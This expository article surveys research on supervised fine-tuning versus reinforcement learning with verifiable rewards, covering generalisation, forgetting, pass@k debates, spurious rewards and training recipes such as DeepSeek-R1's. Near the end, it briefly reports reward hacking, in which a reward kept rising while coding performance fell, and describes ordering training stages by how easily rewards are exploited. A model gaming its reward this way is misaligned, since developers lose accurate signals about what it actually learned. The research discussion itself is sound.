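GRPO learns nothing from a problem if every rollout fails, whereas SFT trains on every demonstration. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) propose in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* that this accidental filtering explains much of the gap in generalisation. They had vision-language models attempt each training example eight times, and called an example easy if every attempt was right, hard if every attempt was wrong, and medium otherwise.

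SFT on only the hard photographs raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on similar photographs by 7.1 points, but lowered it by 14.1 points on artistic pictures of the same kinds of object. Training on the medium-difficulty photographs raised accuracy on both, by 7.3 points on the photographs and 1.4 points on the artistic pictures. The hard examples produced much larger gradients, so a small number of them could dominate training. Making them just 5% of the data reduced accuracy on the artistic pictures by 3.7 points.

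Lu and colleagues then compared SFT without the hard examples (filtered SFT) with GRPO on all examples. On four test sets that differed from the training data, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 57.6% after ordinary SFT, 59.5% after GRPO and 62.1% after filtered SFT. The methods ranked in the same order for the 3-billion-parameter model, but the differences were smaller.

Reinforcement learning also reduced accuracy somewhat here. The larger model recognised 57.3% of the artistic pictures before this training, 51.4% after GRPO, 49.6% after ordinary SFT and 55.9% after filtered SFT. The filter may matter less in mathematics, since a hard equation still has a definite answer, while a picture can be hard because its label is ambiguous.

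The number of examples also matters. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that many comparisons give SFT one solution per problem, while reinforcement learning uses eight or more rollouts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve sets of other reasoning tasks, including science and planning. GRPO raised the model's average score on these tasks from 33.8% to 43.8%.

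With one correct solution per problem, SFT matched GRPO in mathematics but not on the other tasks. Solutions from the GRPO-trained model transferred better than those from the larger Qwen3-14B, and a mixture with 70% from the GRPO-trained model transferred best. Hou and colleagues then increased the amount of data:

- With about 39,000 solutions, as many as GRPO had found correct, SFT came close to GRPO on the other tasks.
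- With another 98,000 solutions that ended in wrong answers, it drew level.
- With the same total and a mixture of 90% from the GRPO-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, it did better than GRPO.

The wrong solutions helped, probably because many contained useful steps before the mistake. Larger datasets also included more of the rarer ways to solve a problem, and models trained on them used these methods more often on the other tasks.

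Part of the measured gap may come more from the format of answers than from reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, the base model scored 9.2%, the GRPO-trained model 45.7%, and the model fine-tuned on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem 1.1%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so a score of 1.1% suggests that the marking program often failed to find an answer in the fine-tuned model's responses, and the score may understate that model's ability.

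### A proof about dead ends

Expert-written solutions usually leave out the failed attempts. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) proves that this omission can put SFT at a serious disadvantage in a simplified model of reasoning, where solving a problem means finding a path through a graph.

The search begins at a fork with W branches, one of which ends at the target. Each branch has K stages, and the model can cross each stage by any of L parallel edges. It chooses its next move based only on the last edge it crossed and the direction it was going. It has no information about which branch is right, so it has to follow one to the end and come back if the target isn't there. Before post-training, it chooses each available move with equal probability.

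SFT trains this model on the shortest paths to each target. These paths never go backwards, so the model learns to keep going forwards, but its probabilities for moves after a backward step don't change. Suppose the model reaches a dead end and goes back one stage. From there, one edge leads further back and L edges lead forwards, so it continues back with probability 1/(L + 1). If it turns round instead, it keeps going forwards, as trained, until it reaches the same dead end.

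RLVR gives a reward for reaching the target and subtracts a penalty for each step. Since the model generates its own paths, it visits dead ends during training, and turning round on the way out reduces its reward. Wei and Kim prove that the model learns to keep going in whichever direction it is already travelling, so it leaves a dead end without turning round.

The expected search time grows in proportion to W × K for the RLVR model and W × Lᴷ for the SFT model, where W is the number of branches, K the number of stages and L the number of parallel edges. In a simulation with W = 15, K = 15 and L = 5, the RLVR model's expected search time fell to 900 steps. For the SFT model, the factor Lᴷ alone is 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion.

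This enormous difference depends on SFT seeing only shortest paths. Wei and Kim also prove that SFT on the RLVR model's paths, including the detours, gives a search time proportional to W × K. A simple program that prevents the model from crossing the same edge twice in the same direction would reduce the original SFT model's time to W × K × L. The proof uses separate parameters for forward and backward moves, so what the model learns about one can't help with the other. Real language models share parameters across situations and might do better.

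The lesson for SFT is to include recoveries from mistakes in the training data, as R1's reasoning traces already do. However, *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) describes a study in which traces with many branches taught models to explore inefficiently, while more direct traces transferred better.

### What happens to earlier skills

In Chu and colleagues' navigation task, the model already chose correctly 80.8% of the time with relative directions before the final training. After SFT, this fell to 1.3%, so the model had failed to generalise and had also lost an existing skill, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

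In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured how much a model forgets after SFT and after GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. After each run, they tested the model's earlier skills on six benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks, covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, following instructions and programming. The GRPO runs used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty.

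A single run's result depends heavily on its settings, since with a high learning rate a model can learn more of the new task but also forget more of the old ones. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with different learning rates, batch sizes and other settings. For each method, they found the best performance on the old benchmarks at each level of accuracy on the new task.

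GRPO improved performance on the new task and hardly changed scores on the old benchmarks. SFT reached similar accuracy on the new task only with substantial forgetting. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a large drop on the old benchmarks. On the chemistry questions, larger models with 7 and 14 billion parameters started with stronger general skills but lost them in the same way during SFT. In a separate experiment, a robot-control model learned to pick up a can, and it kept more of its ability to open and close drawers with reinforcement learning than with SFT.

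### KL divergence as a predictor

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the best single predictor of forgetting under both methods was the forward KL divergence from the original model to the trained one, averaged over prompts from the new task. Developers can estimate this without any data from the old tasks, which is useful because a general model has too many skills to test every one.

Exploring this with language models would have required many expensive runs, so they also built a toy task. A small network learned to classify pictures of clothing and to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. It answered the even-or-odd question by naming any digit of the same parity, so for a picture of a 4 it could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Further training on the digits made the network forget how to classify the clothing.

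The task shows how two equally accurate models can differ in KL divergence. Suppose the original network gives each even digit a probability of 20%. Reinforcement learning has no reason to change this, because every answer earns the reward, and the divergence stays at zero. One of the SFT datasets labelled every even picture "0". If training on it raises that answer to 96% and leaves 1% for each of the other four, the divergence is

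0.2 × log(0.2/0.96) + 0.8 × log(0.2/0.01) = 2.08 nats

although the network is no more accurate than before.

Across hundreds of runs per method, a curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). SFT and reinforcement learning runs fell on the same curve, as did SFT runs with different labels. A curve based on the reverse divergence had an R² of 0.93. Measures of how much the network's parameters had changed reached at most 0.58, and measures of change in its internal activity at most 0.55. In the language models, the same kind of curve had an R² of 0.71, a strong relationship that still leaves 29% of the variation unexplained. Some of that is probably due to measurement noise.

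A short calculation shows why reinforcement learning would favour small changes. Let S be the set of correct answers, p(S) the probability that the original model gives one of them, and p_S the original model restricted to those answers. For any model q that always answers correctly,

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p_S) − log p(S)

The last term is the same for every such q, so the divergence is smallest when q = p_S. This model gives wrong answers zero probability and keeps the relative odds of the right ones. If the original model is right half the time, the minimum divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats. If the trained model always reproduces a demonstration that had a probability of 1% under the original model, the divergence is at least log 100, or 4.6 nats.

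When the reward is 0 or 1, each policy-gradient update moves the model towards its own current distribution restricted to correct answers. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, repeating this update leads to the policy closest to the starting model, measured by reverse KL divergence, among those that always answer correctly. They call this preference for nearby solutions RL's razor. The proof explains why RL tends to stay close to the starting model, but it doesn't guarantee that a real run will, because its conditions do not generally hold for neural networks. It also concerns reverse KL divergence, whereas forward KL divergence predicted forgetting best.

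### On-policy sampling or negative examples?

GRPO differs from SFT in two ways that could explain the results. It is on-policy, meaning it trains on text the current model generates, and it pushes the model away from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues report that a concurrent study by Lai and others also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but attributed it to the use of wrong answers as negative examples.

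To separate the two explanations, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions:

| Method | Source of the training text | Trains on wrong answers? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The current model | Yes | Low |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The current model | No | Low |
| SFT | Another model | No | High |
| SimPO | Other models | Yes | High |

1–0 Reinforce is SFT on the model's own correct answers, sampled afresh throughout training. SimPO raises the probability of a correct answer relative to a wrong one, and in this test both answers came from other models. The two on-policy methods behaved alike, and at the same accuracy they caused much smaller KL divergence than SFT. SimPO behaved like SFT, so training against wrong answers did not by itself reduce forgetting.

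The similarity between GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce is expected, since their average updates point in the same direction. The comparison is strong evidence that negative examples are not the main cause, at least on this task. However, the test covered only one subject and one small model, and SimPO's loss differs from SFT's in more ways than its use of wrong answers. Negative examples might still matter in longer runs, where noise in individual updates can accumulate.

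Two further results suggest that the training data matter more than the loss. In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated labels that were always correct and as close as possible to the original network's answers. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. They also used SFT to train a second model on the outputs of one trained with reinforcement learning, and the second matched the first's balance between accuracy on the new task and forgetting.

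The second result is more practical because nobody can calculate the ideal distribution for a real mathematics problem. It also agrees with Hou and colleagues' finding on generalisation that solutions from the GRPO-trained model were better SFT data than solutions from a larger model.

### Tests of the explanation in 2026

Later work supports the idea that on-policy data matters even without a reward. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes self-distillation fine-tuning, in which a model that has been shown a demonstration acts as the teacher for the same model without the demonstration. The student learns from text it wrote itself, and it forgets less while learning the new skill.

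The same paper also urges caution in comparing the two directions of KL divergence. In one theoretical study it discusses, the forward objective fitted only the new data, while the reverse objective fitted a mixture that included the old behaviour. Because the targets also differed, the reverse-KL model's advantage did not come from the direction alone.

A small KL divergence on the new task also doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its old skills. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a limit on forgetting that depends on the divergence measured on text from the old task. A small change on the new task therefore prevents forgetting only if the two kinds of text are similar enough. For example, a model trained on arithmetic might change very little on arithmetic prompts but get worse at translation. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, the divergences on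 the new and old tasks evidently moved together, but that may not hold for every pair of tasks.

A KL penalty alone does not necessarily prevent forgetting. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on a series of visual tasks and found that the standard penalty had only a modest effect. The penalty is separate from the reward, so when two rollouts do equally well on the new task, it does not favour the one that preserves more of the old behaviour. The paper instead adds a measure of retention to the reward, so that rollout receives a higher advantage.

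## Does reinforcement learning teach new abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

Reinforcement learning can do both. On standard mathematics and programming problems, RLVR mostly makes models more reliable at solving problems that the base model could already solve in a few of its attempts. But in experiments that controlled what a model had learned beforehand, RLVR also taught models to solve problems they had almost never solved, mainly by combining skills they already had.

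### Counting success over many attempts

Researchers usually try to separate the two effects with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p and its attempts are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A base model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 0.02, but its pass@256 is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 0.994. If RLVR raises its success rate to 80%, pass@1 becomes 40 times as high, but pass@256 barely changes. The trained model is much more useful, but anyone willing to sample and check 256 answers could probably have gotten a correct one from the base model.

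Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions when averaged over many problems. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training raises one success rate to 90% and lowers the other to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 99% to 50%.

Nobody can observe p directly, and putting the measured success rate into the formula gives a result that is too low on average. Researchers instead sample n answers, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and calculate

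1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only wrong answers. In the bakery problem, two of the four attempts were correct. Of the six possible pairs of attempts, only one contains two wrong answers, so the estimate of pass@2 is 5/6, or 0.83. The simple formula would give 0.75. The estimator is unbiased because every group of k answers is itself a fair sample of k attempts.

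Language models give every token some probability, so the base model could produce any correct solution given enough attempts. A "new" ability therefore has to mean one the base model is very unlikely to show in any practical number of attempts. Even 1,024 failures in a row only show, with 95% confidence, that the model's success rate on a problem is below about 0.3%.

### Base models catch up on standard benchmarks

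*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The mathematics tests covered Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on six benchmarks. The RLVR models did better at k = 1, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

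The table shows what happened to Qwen2.5-7B during one GRPO run. The Omni-MATH results are for 821 competition problems that the researchers kept out of training.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

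On Omni-MATH, pass@1 nearly tripled while pass@256 fell by 5 points, or about 43 problems. Most of that drop came after step 150, when pass@1 was rising slowly. In a separate comparison of six reinforcement-learning algorithms, three finished barely above the base model's 69.1%. The evidence that RLVR added little coverage is therefore stronger than the evidence that it always reduces coverage.

On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the RLVR model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned a high probability to the RLVR model's answers, though they checked this on only two problems. They conclude that the RLVR model's reasoning was already present in the base model.

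By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored clearly higher than its base model at every k. SFT can therefore expand the range of problems a model can solve if the demonstrations contain something new to it. But R1 had itself been through extensive reinforcement learning and started from a much larger base model, so the comparison can't show where the new solutions originally came from.

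*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast after training the same Qwen model on the same dataset, once with SFT and once with DAPO. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher with one attempt per problem (40.8% against 36.0%), but SFT scored higher with 256 (66.9% against 55.2%). Unlike DAPO, which had only the model's own attempts to learn from, SFT had worked solutions.

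### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of producing the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. A high pass@1024 on AIME is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve the problems.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed counting an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning trace and its final answer are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with DAPO, and had a small DeepSeek model judge each trace several times. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as before, but the RLVR model stayed well ahead on the stricter measure for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to k = 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because that exam appeared after Qwen's training data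 was collected.

The RLVR model's advantage was small on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, which the base model could solve with valid reasoning within a few attempts, and it had no advantage on Minerva. So the study shows that some of the base model's success at large k on AIME came from bad reasoning, but not that the RLVR model's valid solutions were new. The judge also required complete reasoning, which counts against a base model that reasons correctly but skips steps.

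Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some of the traces. Among the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one valid trace, as did five of the six AIME 2024 problems they could judge. These are small samples from a smaller model, so they don't contradict Wen and colleagues' results. Lucky guesses are also a poor explanation for the programming results, since a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

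Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO makes correct traces more common, assuming that correct traces lead to right answers more often than incorrect ones do. This is reasonable for hard mathematics but doesn't hold everywhere. Yu and colleagues found that on tasks a model could learn without traces, outcome rewards often made the traces less informative. In Wen and colleagues' training run, the model eventually answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of the traces behind those answers were still flawed.

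### Does longer training help?

In another reply, NVIDIA's ProRL developers argued that earlier studies had stopped reinforcement learning after a few hundred steps, before models had time to find new ways to reason, according to *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 for far longer. To keep its answers varied, they used DAPO's changes to clipping and sampling and periodically reset the reference model for the KL penalty. They reported that the trained model solved some problems the starting model missed even with extensive sampling.

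Wu and colleagues, who include four of ProRL's developers, later tested the ProRL models with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question. The second version solved 48 questions that the starting model had missed, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics. The results varied a lot by task.

| Task | Attempts | Starting model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
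| Hard graph colouring | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| Hard graph colouring | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Counting animals' legs | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| Counting animals' legs | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

On the first task, RLVR made an existing ability reliable. On the second, it improved the model's first attempts, but the model could no longer solve some problems at all. On a few other tasks, including a version of graph colouring with 20 points, ProRL kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested. ProRL therefore shows that long training can extend what a model solves on some tasks, but not that it does so overall.

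The gains also do not continue indefinitely. *BroRL* (2025) reports that the second ProRL model had reached a plateau after 3,000 steps. When training continued unchanged, the model's score on a collection of puzzles peaked at 62.10 and then fell to 61.45. When training continued with more rollouts per problem, the score rose to 63.09. These differences are small, but they suggest that the variety of attempts matters as well as the number of steps.

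*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why long training can reduce coverage. If one of eight rollouts succeeds on a problem, the model's success rate is probably around 12.5%, and its pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't improve its pass@256, but it can still narrow the kinds of solution the model produces, which may leave it unable to solve other problems. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems for 20 passes, the last 15 passes raised average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

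Training only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed raised pass@256 on difficult benchmarks above the base model's. GRPO provides no learning signal when every rollout in a group fails, but in this experiment each wrong answer received a reward of −1, which can push the model away from its failed attempts and towards other answers.

In ordinary training, too, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number stopped being solvable. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model with a 0.3% success rate will solve a problem within 256 attempts only about half the time. Still, Chen and colleagues are right that a fall in average pass@256 doesn't show that a model learned nothing new.

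### Combining known skills

A model might know every step of a solution and still be unable to put the steps together. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to do this, using functions that transform strings of letters. For example, suppose f reverses a word and g deletes its vowels. When asked for g(f("stone")), a model that has learned both functions separately should turn "stone" into "enots" and then into "nts".

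After reinforcement learning, the models could apply unseen combinations of functions, including some with more functions than any in training. The skill also transferred to a different task for which the models knew only the individual operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results. Because the functions were artificial, the models are unlikely to have seen the combinations in pretraining. The results are therefore better evidence of a new skill than a gain on a familiar mathematics benchmark would be.

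Other experiments found narrower conditions for success:

- In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills often exceeded 69% on each one but mostly failed on problems that needed two together. On problems that called for a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero.
- *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, whereas training on individual skills might not be enough for combining them.
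- In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five algebra problems worked well if earlier SFT had included chains of two. Without those examples it brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part.

The first two results are consistent with Yuan and colleagues' if models learn to combine skills only when the reward depends on combining them. Rewarding only separate skills provides no training signal for combining them. The third result is harder to reconcile, and *Select and Improve* describes its findings as in tension with theirs. One possible reason is that a model that has never chained two problems will almost never get a chain of three right, so training has almost no correct answers to reinforce.

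### Experiments that control pretraining

Most of these disputes are hard to settle with ordinary models because nobody outside the developer knows exactly what was in the pretraining data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by pretraining their own 100-million-parameter models on synthetic word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained the models with GRPO on problems of different lengths. An attempt counted as correct only if every step and the answer were right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

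On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RLVR raised pass@1 but never pass@128, which is the pattern Yue and colleagues found. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42 points when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve. The gains disappeared when the training problems were so hard that the model had no successes to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a curriculum to deal with this.

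Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of pretraining data made up of problems set in a second context, with different people and objects but the same arithmetic. All of these problems were of the simplest kind, with two operations. When they made up 0.1% of the data or less, reinforcement learning didn't extend the model's skills to the new context. When they made up 1%, it did, even for problems with 20 operations. The model needed basic familiarity with the second context, but not examples of hard problems in that context.

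In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model on rules for rewriting strings, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They then had it reduce a long string to a single target letter within 256 tokens and rewarded it only for ending on the right letter. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens.

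The base model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts per problem, while the trained model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. The trained model had learned to merge several rules into one step, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a". The shortcuts were valid, and it reused them on later problems. They became common only after about 5,000 training iterations and overtook single rules at around 12,500, so a short run would have missed them.

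Fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts improved performance faster than GRPO at first, but the gains then levelled off. The fine-tuned model learned the invalid shortcuts in those attempts, whereas GRPO also compared successful attempts with failed ones at the same problem. Since the two methods make the same average update on fresh rollouts, GRPO presumably did better because its updates were less noisy.

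The shortcuts emerged reliably only if the pretraining data often included shortening rules applied several times in a row. Including more of these rules without such sequences did not have the same effect.

Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logical circuits written in unfamiliar symbols. A short round of SFT taught it to remove one element at a time. The researchers tested it on four increasing levels of difficulty, with 40 problems at each. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them with 16 attempts per problem, while the SFT model rarely solved any with 1,024. The GRPO model also correctly used a kind of shortcut that training had never required, on seven of the nine circuits the researchers checked for it.

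This is the clearest evidence in the debate that RLVR can teach a model procedures it effectively lacked. But the problems were hard mainly because of the token limit. With a higher limit, the starting models might have solved many of them by applying one rule at a time, so RLVR taught them to reach answers in fewer steps rather than to reach a kind of answer that had been impossible before.

### Random rewards and a single example

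*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes a study in which Qwen's mathematics models improved substantially on MATH-500 even though training assigned rewards at random. Other experiments found gains from rewarding wrong answers and from training on just one mathematics problem. The answer to one problem contains only a few bits of information, far too little to teach a model competition mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability.

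Random rewards are even stranger, because they act like a baseline and their average effect should be zero. Researchers have offered several explanations for the gains:

- **Existing habits.** Qwen's mathematics models often reason by writing code, and the original study suggested that training made them do this more.
- **Clipping.** Because clipping holds back rare tokens more than likely ones, random pushes may strengthen what the model already tends to write.
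- **Remembered answers.** *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen had seen the MATH-500 problems in pretraining and often knew the answers, but seldom gave them in the required format. Learning the format was then enough to raise its score.

The first two explanations are compatible, since clipping could be what strengthens the habits. But clipping has no effect in runs that make only one update per batch, so it can't be the full explanation for those runs.

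The best test used arithmetic problems generated after Qwen's training, so Qwen could not have memorised them. According to *Probe with Participation Trophies*, correct rewards produced sustained gains on these problems, while random and incorrect rewards did not. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect of spurious rewards to a circuit in the model that retrieves memorised answers. These findings are strong evidence for memorisation on MATH-500, though a useful habit has less room to improve results on new arithmetic problems than on competition problems.

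The gains from faulty rewards mostly did not appear in other model families. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) investigated why. In mathematics and science, Qwen models generalised well even from scarce data or noisy rewards. Llama models did not, and neither did Qwen on graph problems. After further pretraining on mathematics, a Llama model behaved much more like Qwen, so the difference evidently came from what the models had already learned rather than from their design.

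Memorisation also affects the main dispute about pass@k. If a test problem was in a base model's training data, the model may reproduce the answer at least once in 256 attempts, and pass@256 will count the problem as solved. This would exaggerate what base models can do by reasoning. Many of Yue and colleagues' mathematics results could be affected, because they come from Qwen models on older benchmarks. Memorisation probably doesn't explain all their results, because they found the same pattern with Llama and on recent programming problems.

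### What solving open problems can tell us

In 2026, AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics. No one had published these solutions, so the systems cannot simply have recalled them. But it is unclear how much RLVR contributed, because the systems also had stronger base models, other kinds of post-training, proof checkers and other software, and far more computation for each problem. Some used many agents working together. The right comparison would be with a base model given the same tools and number of attempts, but developers have not published one.

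Long proofs also blur the distinction between reliability and ability. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps, and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. If one mistake ruins the proof, the model succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts, and its pass@256 is 0.7%. If training raises its reliability on each step to 99%, it succeeds 37% of the time. By the usual measure, the model has gained a new ability, although it has only become more reliable at steps it could already do.

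## How are the two methods combined, and when does each serve better?

Developers usually start with SFT and then use RLVR, though some alternate between the two. SFT works better when good demonstrations exist or when the model almost never succeeds by itself. RLVR works better when a program can check results reliably and the model already succeeds on some attempts. Several newer methods train the model on demonstrations and rewards at the same time.

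### The four stages of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages to correct the faults of R1-Zero, which reasoned well but mixed languages and followed instructions poorly.

The first stage was SFT on a few thousand readable traces, to set the style of the reasoning. R1-Zero generated the drafts. DeepSeek kept those with correct answers and a readable format, and had its ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite them in one language. People rewrote some traces by hand as examples and checked the results. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the main motive was a better product, since users find first-person reasoning more engaging. The paper acknowledges that this style may also lead users to trust the model more than they should.

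The second stage was RLVR, to improve the reasoning itself, with the extra reward for keeping to one language.

For the third stage, DeepSeek went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 were correct, readable traces from the second-stage model. The other 200,000 covered tasks that RLVR had done little to train, such as writing, translation and software engineering.

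The last stage was 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning to make the model more helpful, safer, and better at reasoning. DeepSeek still used rules to score the reasoning problems, but used learned reward models to score general requests. It used the preference rewards only in the final 400 steps, because longer training with them led to reward hacking. In one run, the reward kept rising while performance in programming contests fell.

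| Test | R1-Zero | First SFT | RLVR | Second SFT | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 12.2% | 6.7% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 53.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred responses) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

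The first SFT started from the base model, not from R1-Zero, so the drop on AIME afterward was not a partial loss of reasoning ability, though DeepSeek describes it as one. R1-Zero scored 15.6% at the start of its training, which suggests that a few thousand demonstrations produced much of the improvement that R1-Zero gained from a very long RLVR run. But the demonstrations existed only because of that run, which took about 101,000 hours of processor time, compared with 41,000 for R1.

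R1's scores stayed below R1-Zero's on GPQA Diamond and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, where R1 scored 78.8% and R1-Zero 88.1%. Training R1 to be more readable and to handle a broader range of tasks may have weakened its reasoning, or it may have had less reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. DeepSeek doesn't report results with any of the four stages left out, so we can't tell whether all of them were necessary.

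### Distilling into a small model or training it directly

DeepSeek also fine-tuned smaller open models on the 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. For comparison, it trained one of these base models, Qwen2.5-32B, directly with RLVR for more than 10,000 steps of 512 rollouts each.

| Test | Direct RLVR | SFT on R1's examples |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
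| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Distillation scored higher on every test, and it is also much cheaper for anyone who can use R1's outputs. But the comparison leaves out the cost of training R1, a model about 20 times larger, and it doesn't show how to make the best model in the first place. DeepSeek concludes that further advances may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

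Small models don't always benefit from direct RLVR, and what they have already learned evidently matters as well as their size. In DeepSeek's early trials, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on AIME, and their responses became repetitive as they grew longer. But Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model, reached 22.3% after about 10,000 updates, compared with 7.9% for the version its developers had post-trained conventionally.

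### An open recipe from 2026

Few companies document their training recipes in enough detail for others to repeat them. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained an open base model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base, using only public data and open-source components. The model has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token.

The recipe has one stage of SFT followed by seven of reinforcement learning. The SFT stage is very large, with three passes through 9 million examples. The examples come from public datasets in which other companies' models, including R1, generated many of the responses, so the stage is partly distillation. After SFT alone, the model scored 90.8% on AIME 2025, while the finished model released by the base model's developer scored 84.2%.

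| Reinforcement-learning stage | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | GPQA Diamond | 68.2% | 73.5% |
| Reasoning | AIME 2025 | 90.8% | 88.0% |
| Programming | LiveCodeBench | 68.6% | 75.9% |
| Following instructions | MultiChallenge | 31.1% | 55.8% |
| General tool use | Tau2-Bench (retail) | 74.0% | 83.8% |
| Programming with tools | SWE-bench Verified | 65.6% | 67.8% |
| Web search | BrowseComp | 34.2% | 37.2% |
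| Human preferences | Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 38.6% | 53.0% |

Reinforcement learning added nothing in competition mathematics, where SFT had left little room for improvement. The AIME score fell by the equivalent of less than one question. Reinforcement learning helped most with following instructions over several turns, where the model was still weak after SFT.

Chang and colleagues ordered the stages from the hardest reward to exploit to the easiest, starting with mathematics and code and ending with the preference reward, so that the model spent less time training against rewards it could exploit. This order doesn't protect earlier gains, because each stage changes the same parameters. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the finished model was back at 65.6%. The team acknowledges that some of its conclusions come from experience rather than controlled tests.

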